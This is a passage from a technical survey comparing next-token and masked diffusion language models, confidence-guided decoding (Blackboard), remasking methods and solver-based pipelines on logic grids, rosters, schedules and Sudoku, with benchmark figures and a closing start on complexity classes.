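In the three-slot puzzle, lines 1 to 4 would shrink to "Cal is not first". Pieces of working can be nested, so the model can explore a guess within a guess and erase the inner one first. The result it keeps must include everything that later steps need, since the model erases the rest.

On the 3-SAT problems in the table above, erasing kept accuracy at 99% or 100% up to ten variables, where accuracy with the ordinary scratchpad had fallen to 50%. The longest sequence with ten variables was 2,507 tokens with erasing and 13,804 without.

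Yang and colleagues also trained a Transformer with 25 million parameters on zebra puzzles. On puzzles with five houses and five attributes, it answered correctly 97% of the time with erasing and 25% with an ordinary scratchpad. On puzzles with three houses and three attributes, both versions reached 99%. Erasing cut the longest sequence for the larger puzzles from 151,192 tokens to 7,705, and to 3,335 with a second rule that lets the model replace its list of possibilities with an updated one.

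The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers scored only one question per puzzle, "who owns the fish", on 100 puzzles. Guessing among the five houses would be right about 20% of the time. With erasing, 78% of the model's reasoning steps matched those of the program that generated its training examples, so its working was less reliable than its answers.

The comparison also disadvantaged the ordinary scratchpad. Both models could read only 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off anything longer, which removed nearly all of the longest traces. The 25% therefore reflects working that did not fit, rather than a model losing track of a history it could read. On the small puzzles, an ordinary scratchpad could match PENCIL, but it needed a larger model and a longer reading window. A separate experiment removed the length limit and used logic problems small enough for both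 methods. PENCIL still learned with less computation, which suggests that a shorter history makes training more efficient even when memory is not a constraint.

Erasing doesn't shorten the search, so the model writes just as many tokens in total. The large zebra puzzles took it an average of 43 seconds each. But PENCIL changes the inference interface, because the procedure running the model can delete text as well as add it. That procedure deletes only finished pieces of working, so the model still cannot go back and change individual entries in the text it has kept.

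## The view that the inference interface causes the failures

Deleting old intermediate steps keeps a search readable, but the answer is still a prefix, which a program can only extend or cut back from the end. Jeon and colleagues think this restriction explains many of the failures on global constraints. Suppose a model writes a roster day by day and reaches Saturday's shifts with no nurse free, because one of them was given an unnecessary shift on Tuesday. To change Tuesday, the program has to delete everything after it, including the entries that were fine.

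A masked diffusion model fills a canvas, a fixed set of blanks, so the program running it can blank out Tuesday's entry and leave the rest alone. The program can also evaluate an incomplete roster by trying an entry in any blank and checking how the model's predictions for the other blanks change. A next-token model's prediction for the next entry gives little information about whether the later entries can still fit together. Jeon and colleagues call this kind of problem solving "blackboard intelligence" and their procedure Blackboard.

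If the inference interface causes the failures, making better use of the canvas should raise a model's score without further training. Jeon and colleagues tested this by training LLaDA once for each task and then changing only the program that fills the blanks.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Blackboard relies on one number, the mean confidence. For each blank, the program takes the probability of the likeliest value, then averages over the blanks:

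C(z) = (1/|M|) Σᵢ maxᵥ p(xᵢ = v | z), summed over the blanks i in M

Here z is the partly filled canvas, M is the set of its blanks, and v runs over the possible values.

The three-slot puzzle shows why this could help. In the first section, an imperfect model spread its probability over four orders of Ann, Ben and Cal. With all three slots blank, the most likely names have probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.65, so the mean confidence is 0.53. If the program writes Cal in the first slot, the mean rises only to 0.55, because the two orders that start with Cal are almost equally likely. If it writes Ann instead, the mean rises to 0.89, because nearly all the remaining probability is on one order. The score therefore favours Ann, the right choice, even though the model gives Cal a higher probability of being first.

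On real puzzles, mean confidence does distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. When LLaDA had filled half of a logic grid, its mean confidence averaged 0.98 on the puzzles it went on to solve and 0.84 on the ones it got wrong. Some of that gap arises because small grids are easier, but Jeon and colleagues also found a gap among grids of the same size. On grids with 36 cells, confidence over the whole attempt averaged 0.82 for solved puzzles and 0.76 for failed ones.

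### Why confidence should track broken constraints

Jeon and colleagues support the score with a bound. Let V(x) be the number of constraints that a complete answer x breaks, and suppose that answers become less probable as they break more:

p(x) ∝ exp(−βV(x))

A larger β makes broken constraints rarer. For a partly filled canvas z, let V*(z) be the smallest number of constraints that any way of completing it would break. The bound limits how much worse than this an average completion is:

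E[V(x) | z] − V*(z) ≤ (|M|/β) × ψ(C(z))

The proof uses entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread. If Z is the sum of exp(−βV) over all completions of the canvas, then −log p(x | z) = βV(x) + log Z for each completion x. Averaging both sides gives the entropy, H = βE[V | z] + log Z. The best completion alone contributes exp(−βV*) to Z, so log Z is at least −βV*, and therefore E[V | z] − V* is at most H/β.

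The other step bounds H using the confidence in each cell. The entropy of a whole canvas is never more than the sum of the entropies of its cells. If a cell has k possible values and the likeliest has probability c, its entropy is at most

ψ(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) + (1 − c) log(k − 1)

A cell reaches this maximum when the other values share the remaining probability equally. Because ψ is concave, its average over the cells is at most ψ of the average confidence. H is therefore at most |M| × ψ(C).

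In the nurse-rostering task, each cell has four possible values: day, late, night and off. For such a cell, ψ is 0.84 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) at a confidence of 0.75 and 0.25 nats at a confidence of 0.95. With ten blanks and β = 5, raising the mean confidence from 0.75 to 0.95 lowers the bound on extra broken constraints from 1.7 to 0.5.

But the bound is relative to the best completion still available, and that completion may break constraints. If the program has already written "Cal, Ben", the model gives Ann a probability of 1 for the last slot. The mean confidence is then 1, yet the answer can't be corrected unless the program changes something it has already written. A search that simply maximised mean confidence would also choose a wrong answer in this example. Only one of the model's four orders ends with Ann, so writing her in the last slot gives a mean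 confidence of 1, compared with 0.89 for writing her in the first.

In practice, the method depends on wrong entries lowering the model's confidence about the remaining blanks, which Jeon and colleagues often observed. They also note that the bound applies to the true probabilities, while the program has only the model's estimates.

Those estimates can be wrong even when the model's confidence is high. *The Confidence Shortcut* tested LLaDA on 200 long additions in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns. When the program filled in the most confident digit first, it got 8.5% of the sums wrong. When it worked from the units column leftwards, the same model got every sum right. The model wrote some of the wrong digits with high confidence while many of the columns the carry had to pass through were still blank.

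### How Blackboard corrects a puzzle

The example below uses a logic grid with 20 cells. Its thresholds are the ones Jeon and colleagues used for logic grids, but its confidence values are made up.

1. The program fills the grid once, one cell at a time, always choosing the cell in which the model is most confident. It records the mean confidence at each step.
2. If the mean confidence stays at 1 throughout the last fifth of the steps, the program keeps the grid. Here it falls to 0.8 with three cells left, which triggers a correction. The program discards the grid and starts again with every cell blank.
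3. The mean confidence of the blank grid is 0.7. Because this is below 0.9, the program searches. It tries up to five likely values for a blank cell, looks three steps ahead from each, and keeps the branch with the highest mean confidence.
4. The mean confidence is now 0.93, so the program returns to filling single cells. One new entry lowers it to 0.88, and the program backtracks by taking that entry out again. If every available entry lowers the mean confidence, it searches again.

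The program continues until the grid is full.

Backtracking undoes only the latest entry, so the program can remove an older mistake only by starting over. A program running a next-token model could also delete the last token or start over, so the canvas mainly adds the score and the freedom to work on any cell next. Blackboard makes much less use of the advantage in the Tuesday example, which was the ability to change one old entry and keep the rest.

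### Three tasks and two matched models

The logic grids come from ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 new puzzles. They are about as large as those in ZebraLogic, but the Z3 solver runs into about twice as many conflicts on them (an average of 59, compared with 29). In the 500 rostering problems, the model assigns a shift to each member of staff on each day. Each problem has exactly one valid roster, which makes the task stricter than most real rostering, where many rosters would be acceptable.

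The third task has 400 job-shop problems, each with three to eight jobs and up to eight machines. The model writes only the order of the jobs on each machine. A program works out the start times, so the model avoids the arithmetic that the Starjob model had to write out. An answer counts as correct if no other schedule finishes earlier.

For each task, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaDA-8B, on the same 30,000 solved examples with matching settings. Before fine-tuning, both scored at or near 0% on all three tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy after fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, LLaMA generates tokens from left to right, and LLaDA generates them in order of confidence.

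| Task | LLaMA, greedy (%) | LLaDA, greedy (%) | LLaDA, Blackboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic-Hard | 34.6 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Nurse rostering | 13.8 | 73.0 | 76.4 |
| Job-shop, optimal schedule | 45.0 | 70.0 | 80.2 |

Blackboard scores far higher than LLaMA on every task, but most of the lead comes before any search or revision. Using LLaDA alone accounts for 43.8 points of the 55.8-point lead on ZebraLogic-Hard and 59.2 points of the 62.6-point lead on rostering.

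A defender of the interface view could reply that greedy LLaDA already benefits from the canvas, because the program can choose which cell to fill next. That is fair, but it shifts the view's emphasis from revision to writing order. It also weakens the evidence, because LLaMA and LLaDA differ in much more than their interfaces. Only the comparison between greedy LLaDA and Blackboard keeps the trained model fixed.

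That step helps most on the hardest logic grids. On the X-Large puzzles, greedy LLaDA solved 51.2% and Blackboard solved 75.2%. The overall gain was smaller on the original ZebraLogic puzzles, from 80.9% to 85.6%. The researchers had rewritten those puzzles so that each value was a single token.

Another experiment suggests that many failures come from a few bad entries. The researchers took the 108 ZebraLogic-Hard puzzles that LLaDA got wrong with greedy decoding, filled in 15% of the correct cells, and ran the model again. It solved 87% of them, and most of those needed only one or two correct cells. This fits the idea that early commitments cause the failures, although a correct cell also gives the model new information that it would otherwise have to find by search.

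### When correction makes answers worse

On rostering, the correction procedure lowers accuracy unless something limits when it runs. When Jeon and colleagues applied it to every roster, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 57.4%. When they used a trigger, the program corrected only the 98 rosters that looked doubtful. Greedy filling had got four of those right, and correction raised this to 21 by repairing 19 and spoiling two. The program left the other 402 rosters unchanged, and 361 of them were right. Judging by these figures, correcting those 402 as well would have left about 95 fewer rosters correct.

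So on this task, mean confidence was good for finding likely failures but poor for guiding the program to a better answer, and most of the doubtful rosters stayed wrong. On ZebraLogic-Hard, correction without the trigger raised accuracy from 78.4% to 86.8%, and the trigger added another 3.6 points.

On job-shop problems, Blackboard samples ten complete schedules when the trigger fires. It then calculates when each would finish and keeps the shortest valid one. This procedure revises nothing and needs no canvas. LLaMA's score also rises, from 45.0% to 63.0%, with the best of ten samples. LLaDA still does better, partly because its individual schedules are better. On the 226 problems that set off the trigger, 51.0% of LLaDA's valid samples were optimal, compared with 35.1% of LLaMA's.

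The trigger is also much less reliable for schedules. When the researchers chose its settings on held-out training problems, only 21.4% of the schedules it flagged were worse than optimal, whereas over 90% of flagged answers on the other two tasks were wrong. The trigger mainly saves computation, since sampling ten schedules for every problem gives similar results.

### What else differs between the two models

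LLaMA and LLaDA both answer directly, with one token per cell and no scratchpad. This restriction probably hurts LLaMA more. It has to fill the top-left cell first, even if that cell depends on many deductions, while LLaDA can start with an easy cell and use the result for harder ones. The cells LLaDA has already filled therefore serve as a scratchpad. A next-token Transformer gained the same benefit in the earlier Sudoku experiments by writing each cell's position along with its digit. The rostering results also suggest that intermediate reasoning helps, since GPT-5.4, which writes from left to right, beat Blackboard there when it could reason first.

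The models also process the problem differently, because LLaMA has a causal mask, whereas LLaDA can relate all the clues to one another in both directions. LLaDA could keep this advantage even if the program filled the grid from left to right.

The two models were also pretrained on different text. Both scored near zero before fine-tuning, so neither could already do the tasks in the required format, but one may still have been more ready to learn them.

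The fine-tuning may have favoured LLaDA, because it repeated a small set of examples many times. Training covered the logic grids 20 times and the job-shop problems 50 times. For rostering, the researchers used the versions of both models from after eight passes. They chose that point based on LLaDA's performance on validation problems, so it may have suited LLaMA less.

Diffusion models can learn much more from repeated data than next-token models can. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on limited amounts of ordinary text. Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about four passes with next-token models, and for up to 100 passes with masked diffusion models. With 100 million tokens of text, next-token models did best at 50 passes and began to overfit beyond that, while the diffusion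 models were still improving after 500.

A likely reason is that masking turns one example into many different exercises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) points out that a sequence of L tokens has L beginnings for a next-token model to continue, but 2ᴸ possible patterns of blanks. For a logic grid with 20 cells, that is 20 exercises versus about a million, many of which are very similar.

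This benefit comes from training, and next-token models can get much of it when only their training changes. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained next-token models on each text in 16 different token orders, their loss came close to that of the diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports nearly identical results for diffusion training and for next-token training with some of the input tokens blanked out. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried a version of this without success, so the two studies disagree about whether blanking out tokens is enough.

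These experiments measured learning from general text, not fine-tuning on puzzles, so they don't show how much of the 43.8-point gap on ZebraLogic-Hard comes from repetition. But they are a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the inference interface. A cleaner comparison would use one trained model and change only the order in which it fills the cells.

The canvas also makes these tasks easier than most problems people give to language models, because its shape is known in advance and every blank corresponds to exactly one decision. In an ordinary written answer, a name or a time may take several tokens, and nobody knows beforehand how many blanks the answer needs. Mean confidence would combine uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the solution. Jeon and colleagues leave open how far their approach extends beyond tasks with this kind of canvas.

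### Route planning and a second kind of roster

The gap between the greedy models nearly disappears on a route-planning task. Jeon and colleagues gave both models 300 problems in which the model has to find the shortest round trip that visits each of six to eight cities once. The distance from one city to another can differ from the distance back.

| Method | Shortest route found (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, greedy | 68.7 |
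| LLaDA, greedy | 70.7 |
| LLaMA, best of ten samples | 89.0 |
| LLaDA, Blackboard (best of ten samples when triggered) | 92.7 |

This task also has a global constraint. Going to the nearest city first can force a long trip later, and a next-token model cannot undo that choice. Yet LLaMA performed about as well as LLaDA, which suggests that a fixed prefix is not always a serious handicap. This is possibly because a route has a natural order, so LLaDA's ability to fill positions in any order helps less. The problems are also small, with at most 5,040 possible routes.

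The result also counts against the other explanations. If LLaDA's lead on logic grids came only from better pretraining or from learning more from repeated examples, some of it should have carried over to routes. The size of the gap probably depends on how well the task suits the order in which the model writes its answer, and perhaps also on the training.

The researchers also tried a rotating-shift roster, in which everyone works each type of shift once and each type appears once a day. Greedy LLaDA solved 95.3% of these, and the trigger flagged exactly the 15 rosters the model got wrong. The search used on the logic grids did not work here, so the researchers sampled ten complete rosters for each of the 15 and kept the one with the highest mean confidence over its last five steps. At least one sample was correct for 13 of the 15, and selecting by confidence gave a correct roster for eight,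 which raised accuracy to 97.8%.

Blackboard is a family of procedures that share a score. The researchers set the trigger separately for each task. For job-shop schedules, routes and rotating shifts, the correction consists of choosing among complete answers.

### Other ways to revise a canvas

Several other methods let a masked diffusion model change tokens that it has already written. Many of them score each token separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, introduced one called PRISM. It defines the quality of a written token as the probability the token would have if it were blank and everything else stayed in place:

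quality of token i = p(xᵢ = yᵢ | the rest of the canvas y)

During PRISM's training, the model fills some blanks in a text, and a small added network learns to predict whether each new token matches the original. When the model writes an answer, the program turns the tokens this network scores lowest back into blanks. PRISM improved results on Sudoku and on short programming problems. In one set of programs, it repaired 19 of 26 syntax errors.

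On ZebraLogic-Hard, though, Jeon and colleagues found that PRISM raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 79.2%. The three-slot puzzle suggests why. Suppose the canvas contains "Cal, Ben, Ann", with every name in the wrong place. If the program blanks out any one name, only that name is left to fill the gap, so each token looks correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score for single tokens cannot fully capture global errors, such as mistakes in reasoning.

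*The Confidence Shortcut* found the same weakness in mazes, where a model had to mark the cells on the path from start to finish. In 80% of the failures it examined, the wrong cells formed one continuous path. Blanking out one cell at a time helped little, because the wrong cells around it still supported the mistake. On long additions, PRISM and another remasking method did not reliably repair the errors of small models whose training had encouraged them to follow their own confidence.

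Mean confidence covers all the blanks together, so it can react to conflicts that a score for one token misses. Jeon and colleagues say the score isn't new. *LoPA* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the same average to make diffusion models faster. It compares several partly filled texts and continues with the one whose remaining blanks the model is most confident about, because it can then fill more of them at once. On school mathematics problems, LoPA took one model from about three tokens per step to ten, but accuracy fell from 78.5% to 73.8%. On ZebraLogic-Hard, it needed about a fifth as many passes through the network as greedy filling, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 73.0%.

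Another approach tries to revise the model's internal representation of an answer instead of its tokens. In *CaLR*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA with a stronger model's map of which steps in a solution depend on which others. With only 200 training puzzles, their version solved 87.9% of 4×4 Sudokus, compared with 77.1% for ordinary LLaDA and 8.6% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. But in a separate comparison, removing the part that guides the revision raised the share of Sudokus solved from 78.6% to 81.4%, which casts doubt on whether revision explains the gain. The paper also gives two very different scores for the same model on school mathematics, 58.4% in the text and 88.2% in a table, so its results are weak evidence for revision.

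### How much revision adds when a model fills one cell at a time

Revision matters most when a program fills many blanks at once. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose which blanks to fill, which written tokens to reconsider, and what to write in each. They compared this method, PURL, with PUMA, a training method that does not allow revision, on 10,000 Sudokus.

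| Cells filled per step | PUMA, no revision (%) | PURL, with revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| 16 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 32 | 57.4 | 71.6 |

With one cell per step, being able to revise made almost no difference. With 32, it made a large one, because the model chooses all 32 digits independently and many of them clash. Those clashes come from filling cells in parallel, which a next-token model never does. The Sudoku result therefore supports revision as a way to make diffusion models faster, but says little about whether next-token models fail because they cannot revise. (These Sudokus were also easy enough for the model without revision to solve nearly all of them, so there was little left to gain.)

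A model that can revise its output may outperform others for reasons besides revision. In a mathematics test where the model writes a short program to solve each problem, PURL got 55.0% right with one token per step, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative, but its average number of edits rounded to 0.00. The improvement must have come from its training and its better choice of which blank to fill next. Revision does help when the model fills more tokens per step. In separate tests that kept the trained model and its way of choosing blanks fixed, switching revision on raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.6 points.

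Zheng and colleagues also found that revision works better when the program uses it sparingly, much as a trigger improved Blackboard's results on rosters. In one comparison, accuracy was 19.0% with no revision, 26.5% when the model could revise at any time, and 30.6% when it could revise only near the end, when it had more of the answer to check early tokens against. The model also had to learn to leave good tokens unchanged. When the researchers removed the part of training that rewarded this, accuracy with eight tokens per step fell from 44.1% to 7.5%.

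Waiting can also improve the replacement. *Closing Performance Gap for Diffusion Language Models under Low Inference Budgets* (2026) describes a procedure that turns a doubtful token into a blank and fills it on the next pass, when the model can account for other changes made in the meantime. At the end, the procedure can recover an answer from an earlier version of the text, which partly protects against a late revision that makes the answer worse.

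Except for the final choice among schedules or routes, all these methods depend on the model's own estimate of where it went wrong. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses an outside check. When a compiler or tests find that a nearly complete program breaks a constraint, the procedure blanks out part of the program and lets the model try again. The check for a roster could be even simpler, since a few lines of code can count the broken rules once someone has written the rules in machine-readable form.

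## The view that a solver should do the search

Once someone has written a roster's rules in machine-readable form, a program can use them to search for a whole roster as well as to count broken rules. On this view, a language model should read the problem and translate it into formal constraints, and a solver should find the answer, so the model never has to commit to one. The solver can change any entry as often as necessary, and a complete solver either finds an answer or proves that none exists. For example, the solver Gurobi solved every task in ConstraintBench, while the best language model broke a constraint in about a third of them.

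### How a constraint solver works

A solver could receive the three-slot puzzle in the form below. This time the people are the variables, and a, b and c are the slot numbers of Ann, Ben and Cal.

- a, b and c are each 1, 2 or 3
- a, b and c are all different
- a ≠ 3
- b = c + 1

The solver begins by ruling out impossible values, a step called propagation. As in the first section, neither Ann nor Cal can be last, so 3 disappears from a's and c's values. Ben cannot be first, because Cal would then need slot 0, so 1 disappears from b's values. That leaves

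a ∈ {1, 2}, b ∈ {2, 3}, c ∈ {1, 2}

Ann and Cal must now take slots 1 and 2 in some order, so Ben must take slot 3. Therefore c = 2 and a = 1.

That last deduction requires the solver to treat "all different" as a single constraint. If we had written a ≠ b, a ≠ c and b ≠ c separately, propagation would have stopped at the line above, because every pair still has compatible values. The solver would then have to branch, which means guessing a value and propagating again. If it guesses b = 2, then c = 1 and Ann has no slot left, so the solver undoes the guess.

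Many modern solvers also learn from such conflicts. They identify the choices that caused the contradiction and add a constraint that forbids that combination. Here the new constraint is just b ≠ 2, which backtracking would have established anyway. But in a large roster, a dead end may depend on only two of the fifty choices made so far. The solver records that those two cannot go together, so it avoids that dead end however the other choices change.

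CP-SAT, part of Google's OR-Tools, combines all three methods. It also calculates bounds on how good an answer could be (Sharma and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*). It can therefore prove that a schedule is the best possible, or return the best one found so far if time runs out.

### Pairing models with checkers

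Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, the best-known advocate of outside help, wants models to do more than translate problems for a solver. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that autoregressive models cannot plan on their own. They think the models retrieve plausible plans instead of working them out, partly because every token gets the same amount of computation. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and even fewer did after the objects and actions were renamed, which makes no difference to a planning program. GPT-4 was also bad at checking answers. When it criticised its own graph-colouring solutions, accuracy fell because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them.

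Their remedy is a loop in which the model proposes a complete plan, several outside programs check it, and the model receives a list of errors and tries again. The loop ends when every checker of a hard constraint accepts the plan, so any plan it returns is correct by the checkers' rules. The loop can still fail if the model never proposes a good plan. Within 15 rounds, accuracy rose to 82% on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking problems. On a version with disguised names, it reached only about 10%, because the model seldom proposed anything plausible.

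Kambhampati and colleagues give two main reasons for not just handing the problem to a solver: formal languages limit what people can ask for, and separate checkers are easier to combine than separate solvers. They concede that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. That concession is important here because solvers can handle logic grids and job-shop schedules.

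Reasoning models then did much better than this argument suggested. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It solved 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. But it solved only 23.6% of a harder set that required at least 20 steps. Given 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. A conventional planner solved all the standard problems in 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds each.

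Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe reasoning models as "better generators" that still need a checker if the user wants a guarantee. In their account, the models improved because a checker picks out their correct answers during training, and learning from those answers moves some of the checker's work into the model. This is a substantial revision of the view, because they also say that the training leaves the architecture unchanged. Kambhampati remains sceptical about scratchpads. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he calls them "mumblings" whose meaning may be incidental to any reasoning the model does.

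### Direct schedules and solver code

*SCHEDBench* allows a comparison between models that write a schedule themselves and models that write a program to find one. Its 1,132 problems come from standard collections of job-shop problems, university timetables, nurse rosters and project schedules. In project scheduling, activities share limited resources, and some must finish before others start. The multi-mode version adds a choice of ways to carry out each activity.

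On the direct track, 13 models had to output only a schedule, with no tools, code or visible working. On the solver-code track, nine of them, not including GPT-5.5, wrote programs, which the researchers ran. Both tracks used the same 470 problems with the same wording. The table gives the percentage of feasible schedules, and the nine-model averages always cover those nine models.

| Family (problems) | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, code | Nine models, direct | Nine models, code |
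|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop (100) | 98.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 46.0 |
| Projects, multi-mode (100) | 53.0 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Projects, single-mode (100) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Nurse rosters, NSPLib (80) | 91.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 3.1 |
| Nurse rosters, INRC (69) | 63.8 | 56.5 | 44.9 | 63.0 | 23.9 |
| Timetables (21) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All (470) | 61.5 | 8.5 | 39.6 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

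Averaged over the nine models, access to a solver made almost no difference to feasibility, because it raised feasibility greatly on job-shop problems but lowered it on rosters. One likely reason for the drop on rosters is that many of the INRC roster rules are preferences, which a feasible roster may ignore but a program still has to encode. When the code worked, it produced better schedules. GPT-5.4's feasible schedules were typically 3.2% worse than the best known with code and 433.5% worse without it, although the two figures cover different problems.

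No program produced a feasible timetable, so a lack of search cannot be the only obstacle to solving timetables. GPT-5.5's score of 4.8% on this task comes from a single success.

The 98-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on direct job-shop answers is suspicious because the models ran on their default settings, which may have let some of them reason privately first. The direct track therefore isn't a reliable test of answering without reasoning. Finding a feasible job-shop schedule also requires no search, because running every operation one after another breaks no rule. Qwen3.5-27B may have done something close to this. In Sharma and Sharma's tests, its feasible direct schedules were typically about eight times as long as the best known.

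GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for 82% of the single-mode projects when the wording was plain and the constraints came in a fixed order, but for only 20% of the same projects when they were paraphrased with new names and a different order. Both versions required the same amount of search, so many of these failures must come from reading the problem and keeping track of it, which a solver cannot help with.

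### A small language between model and solver

To write ordinary solver code, a model must make many decisions that aren't part of the problem, such as how to declare variables and what bounds to give them. Sharma and Sharma, who also built SCHEDBench, designed a language called SDDL to remove these decisions. It has only seven kinds of statement. The model lists the tasks and resources and writes lines such as `before("a", "b")`. A compiler then creates the variables and the constraint that b starts no earlier than a ends. It also writes each constraint in the form that propagates best, like the single "all different" above, which worked better than three separate inequalities.

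They compared three methods on 300 job-shop and project problems, again measuring the percentage of feasible schedules:

| Model | Direct | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 1.3 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 56.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 53.3 | not tested |

Both solver methods used CP-SAT, so the gains from SDDL come from easier translation. Qwen's attempts produced no scorable schedule 62.7% of the time with ordinary code, often because the program crashed, and 16.0% of the time with SDDL. At least half of Qwen's feasible SDDL schedules matched the best known.

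The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is the most informative about the causes of failure. The model writes both schedules and programs from left to right, yet its programs led to feasible schedules twelve times as often as writing the schedules directly. So on many problems it could state the constraints well enough but couldn't find a schedule that satisfied them. Stating them is easier in one important respect, because the model can usually write each constraint by looking at one part of the problem, without knowing the answer.

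But the comparison doesn't show why the direct attempts failed. The direct track also banned visible working, so the cause could be the writing order, the training or the missing scratchpad. The model and solver succeeded together, which doesn't settle whether a next-token model has a structural limit when it answers directly.

### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A solver's guarantee covers only the constraints it receives. Suppose the model reverses the second clue of the three-slot puzzle and writes c = b + 1. The solver then returns Ann, Ben, Cal and can prove that no other order works, although the clue requires Ben to be directly after Cal. If the model leaves out the clue about Ann, the solver may return Cal, Ben, Ann, the same wrong order that greedy decoding produced in the first section.

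Sharma and Sharma's figures put an upper limit on how often this happened. With GPT-5.5's solver code, 53.3% of attempts gave a feasible schedule and 5.0% gave nothing the researchers could score. The other 41.7% either found no solution or returned a schedule that broke one of the original constraints. For Qwen with SDDL, that share was 28.7%. Both shares include failures the user would have known about as well as silent errors.

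The researchers also examined 40 failed SDDL translations by hand and identified the main cause in 36. In 19 of these, all the tasks were present but some of the "before" links were missing or garbled. One program copied all 32 tasks correctly, with every duration and resource, but left out two links. Another six referred to a real activity that the program had never declared. In one case, the model had confused "Waste Removal Planning" with "North Waste Removal Planning". That mistake crashed the program, whereas a missing link produces no error. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that break a grammar, wouldn't catch a missing link either.

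Small error rates matter because these problems have so many constraints. The single-mode projects in SCHEDBench average 322. If a model copied each constraint correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 322 right only 72% of the time. But the number of constraints isn't the whole explanation. With SDDL, Qwen reached 96% on job-shop problems, which have even more constraints, and 17% on single-mode projects. A job's operations form a simple chain, while the links between a project's activities form an irregular network that is probably harder to copy. Logic grids have far fewer clues to translate, which may help explain why a small model did so well on ZebraLogic with a solver's help.

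In these studies, the checker used the original data, so it could catch a bad translation. A manager who describes a roster in an email has no such data. If the same model writes both the constraints and the checker, both can contain the same misreading, and the check will miss it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a human expert review the formal rules once for each kind of problem. *SokoBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. People wrote and verified the rules of the game, so the model describes only the particular puzzle before a planner searches for a solution. This method was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

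The same division of labour appears in everyday use. In *Solving a corn puzzle with CP-SAT*, the programmer patrick (2026) asked Claude to solve a 3D-printed puzzle whose pieces slide onto a cob. Claude wrote a program that called CP-SAT, rather than the hand-written backtracking search patrick had expected. It needed human help with the translation, because it had misread the shapes of some pieces.

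### A model inside the solver

A model can also help with the search itself, in a role where its mistakes can only slow it down. *DiBS* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Sudoku solver that already has the exact rules. The solver always branches on the cell with the fewest possible digits. When that cell has exactly two, a small masked diffusion model takes the unfinished grid as input and ranks the two digits. The solver tries the higher-ranked digit first and the other one if that fails. It never rules out a digit because of the model's ranking, so it still finds a solution whenever one exists.

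If the model ranks the right digit first with probability p, the average cost of the decision is

cost = T(right branch) + (1 − p) × T(wrong branch)

where T is the work needed to explore a branch. If the wrong branch takes 1,000 steps to exhaust, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 saves 300 steps on average. Good advice is therefore worth most on hard puzzles, where a wrong guess can go unnoticed for a long time.

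On more than 49,000 Sudokus with only 17 clues, DiBS examined an average of 1,399 search states per puzzle, compared with 1,667 for the best conventional method tested. But it took 9.2 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.0. The model's calculations account for 22.4% of that time, so DiBS would have been slower even if they had taken no time. The two methods ran on different hardware, which makes the times harder to compare. In a smaller test, using the model at every branch cut the number of states by another 41% but more than doubled the time.

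None of the rival Sudoku methods learned from conflicts, but Liu and colleagues separately compared DiBS with Glucose4, a solver that does, on 3-SAT formulas. With nine variables, DiBS examined 5.9 states on average and Glucose4 examined 6.7. On their slowest 5% of formulas, DiBS took at least 13.5 milliseconds and Glucose4 took at least 0.11. The formulas were so small that running the diffusion model took up most of DiBS's time.

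## What has been proved about next-token generation

Handing a search to a solver does not make the search easy. On some constraint problems, every known program takes exponential time in the worst case, and computer scientists have used this difficulty to prove limits on next-token models. Unlike the experiments so far, the proofs cover every model of a given kind, including ones that nobody has trained. They rely on four classes of problem:

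- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n³.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as whether a feasible roster exists.
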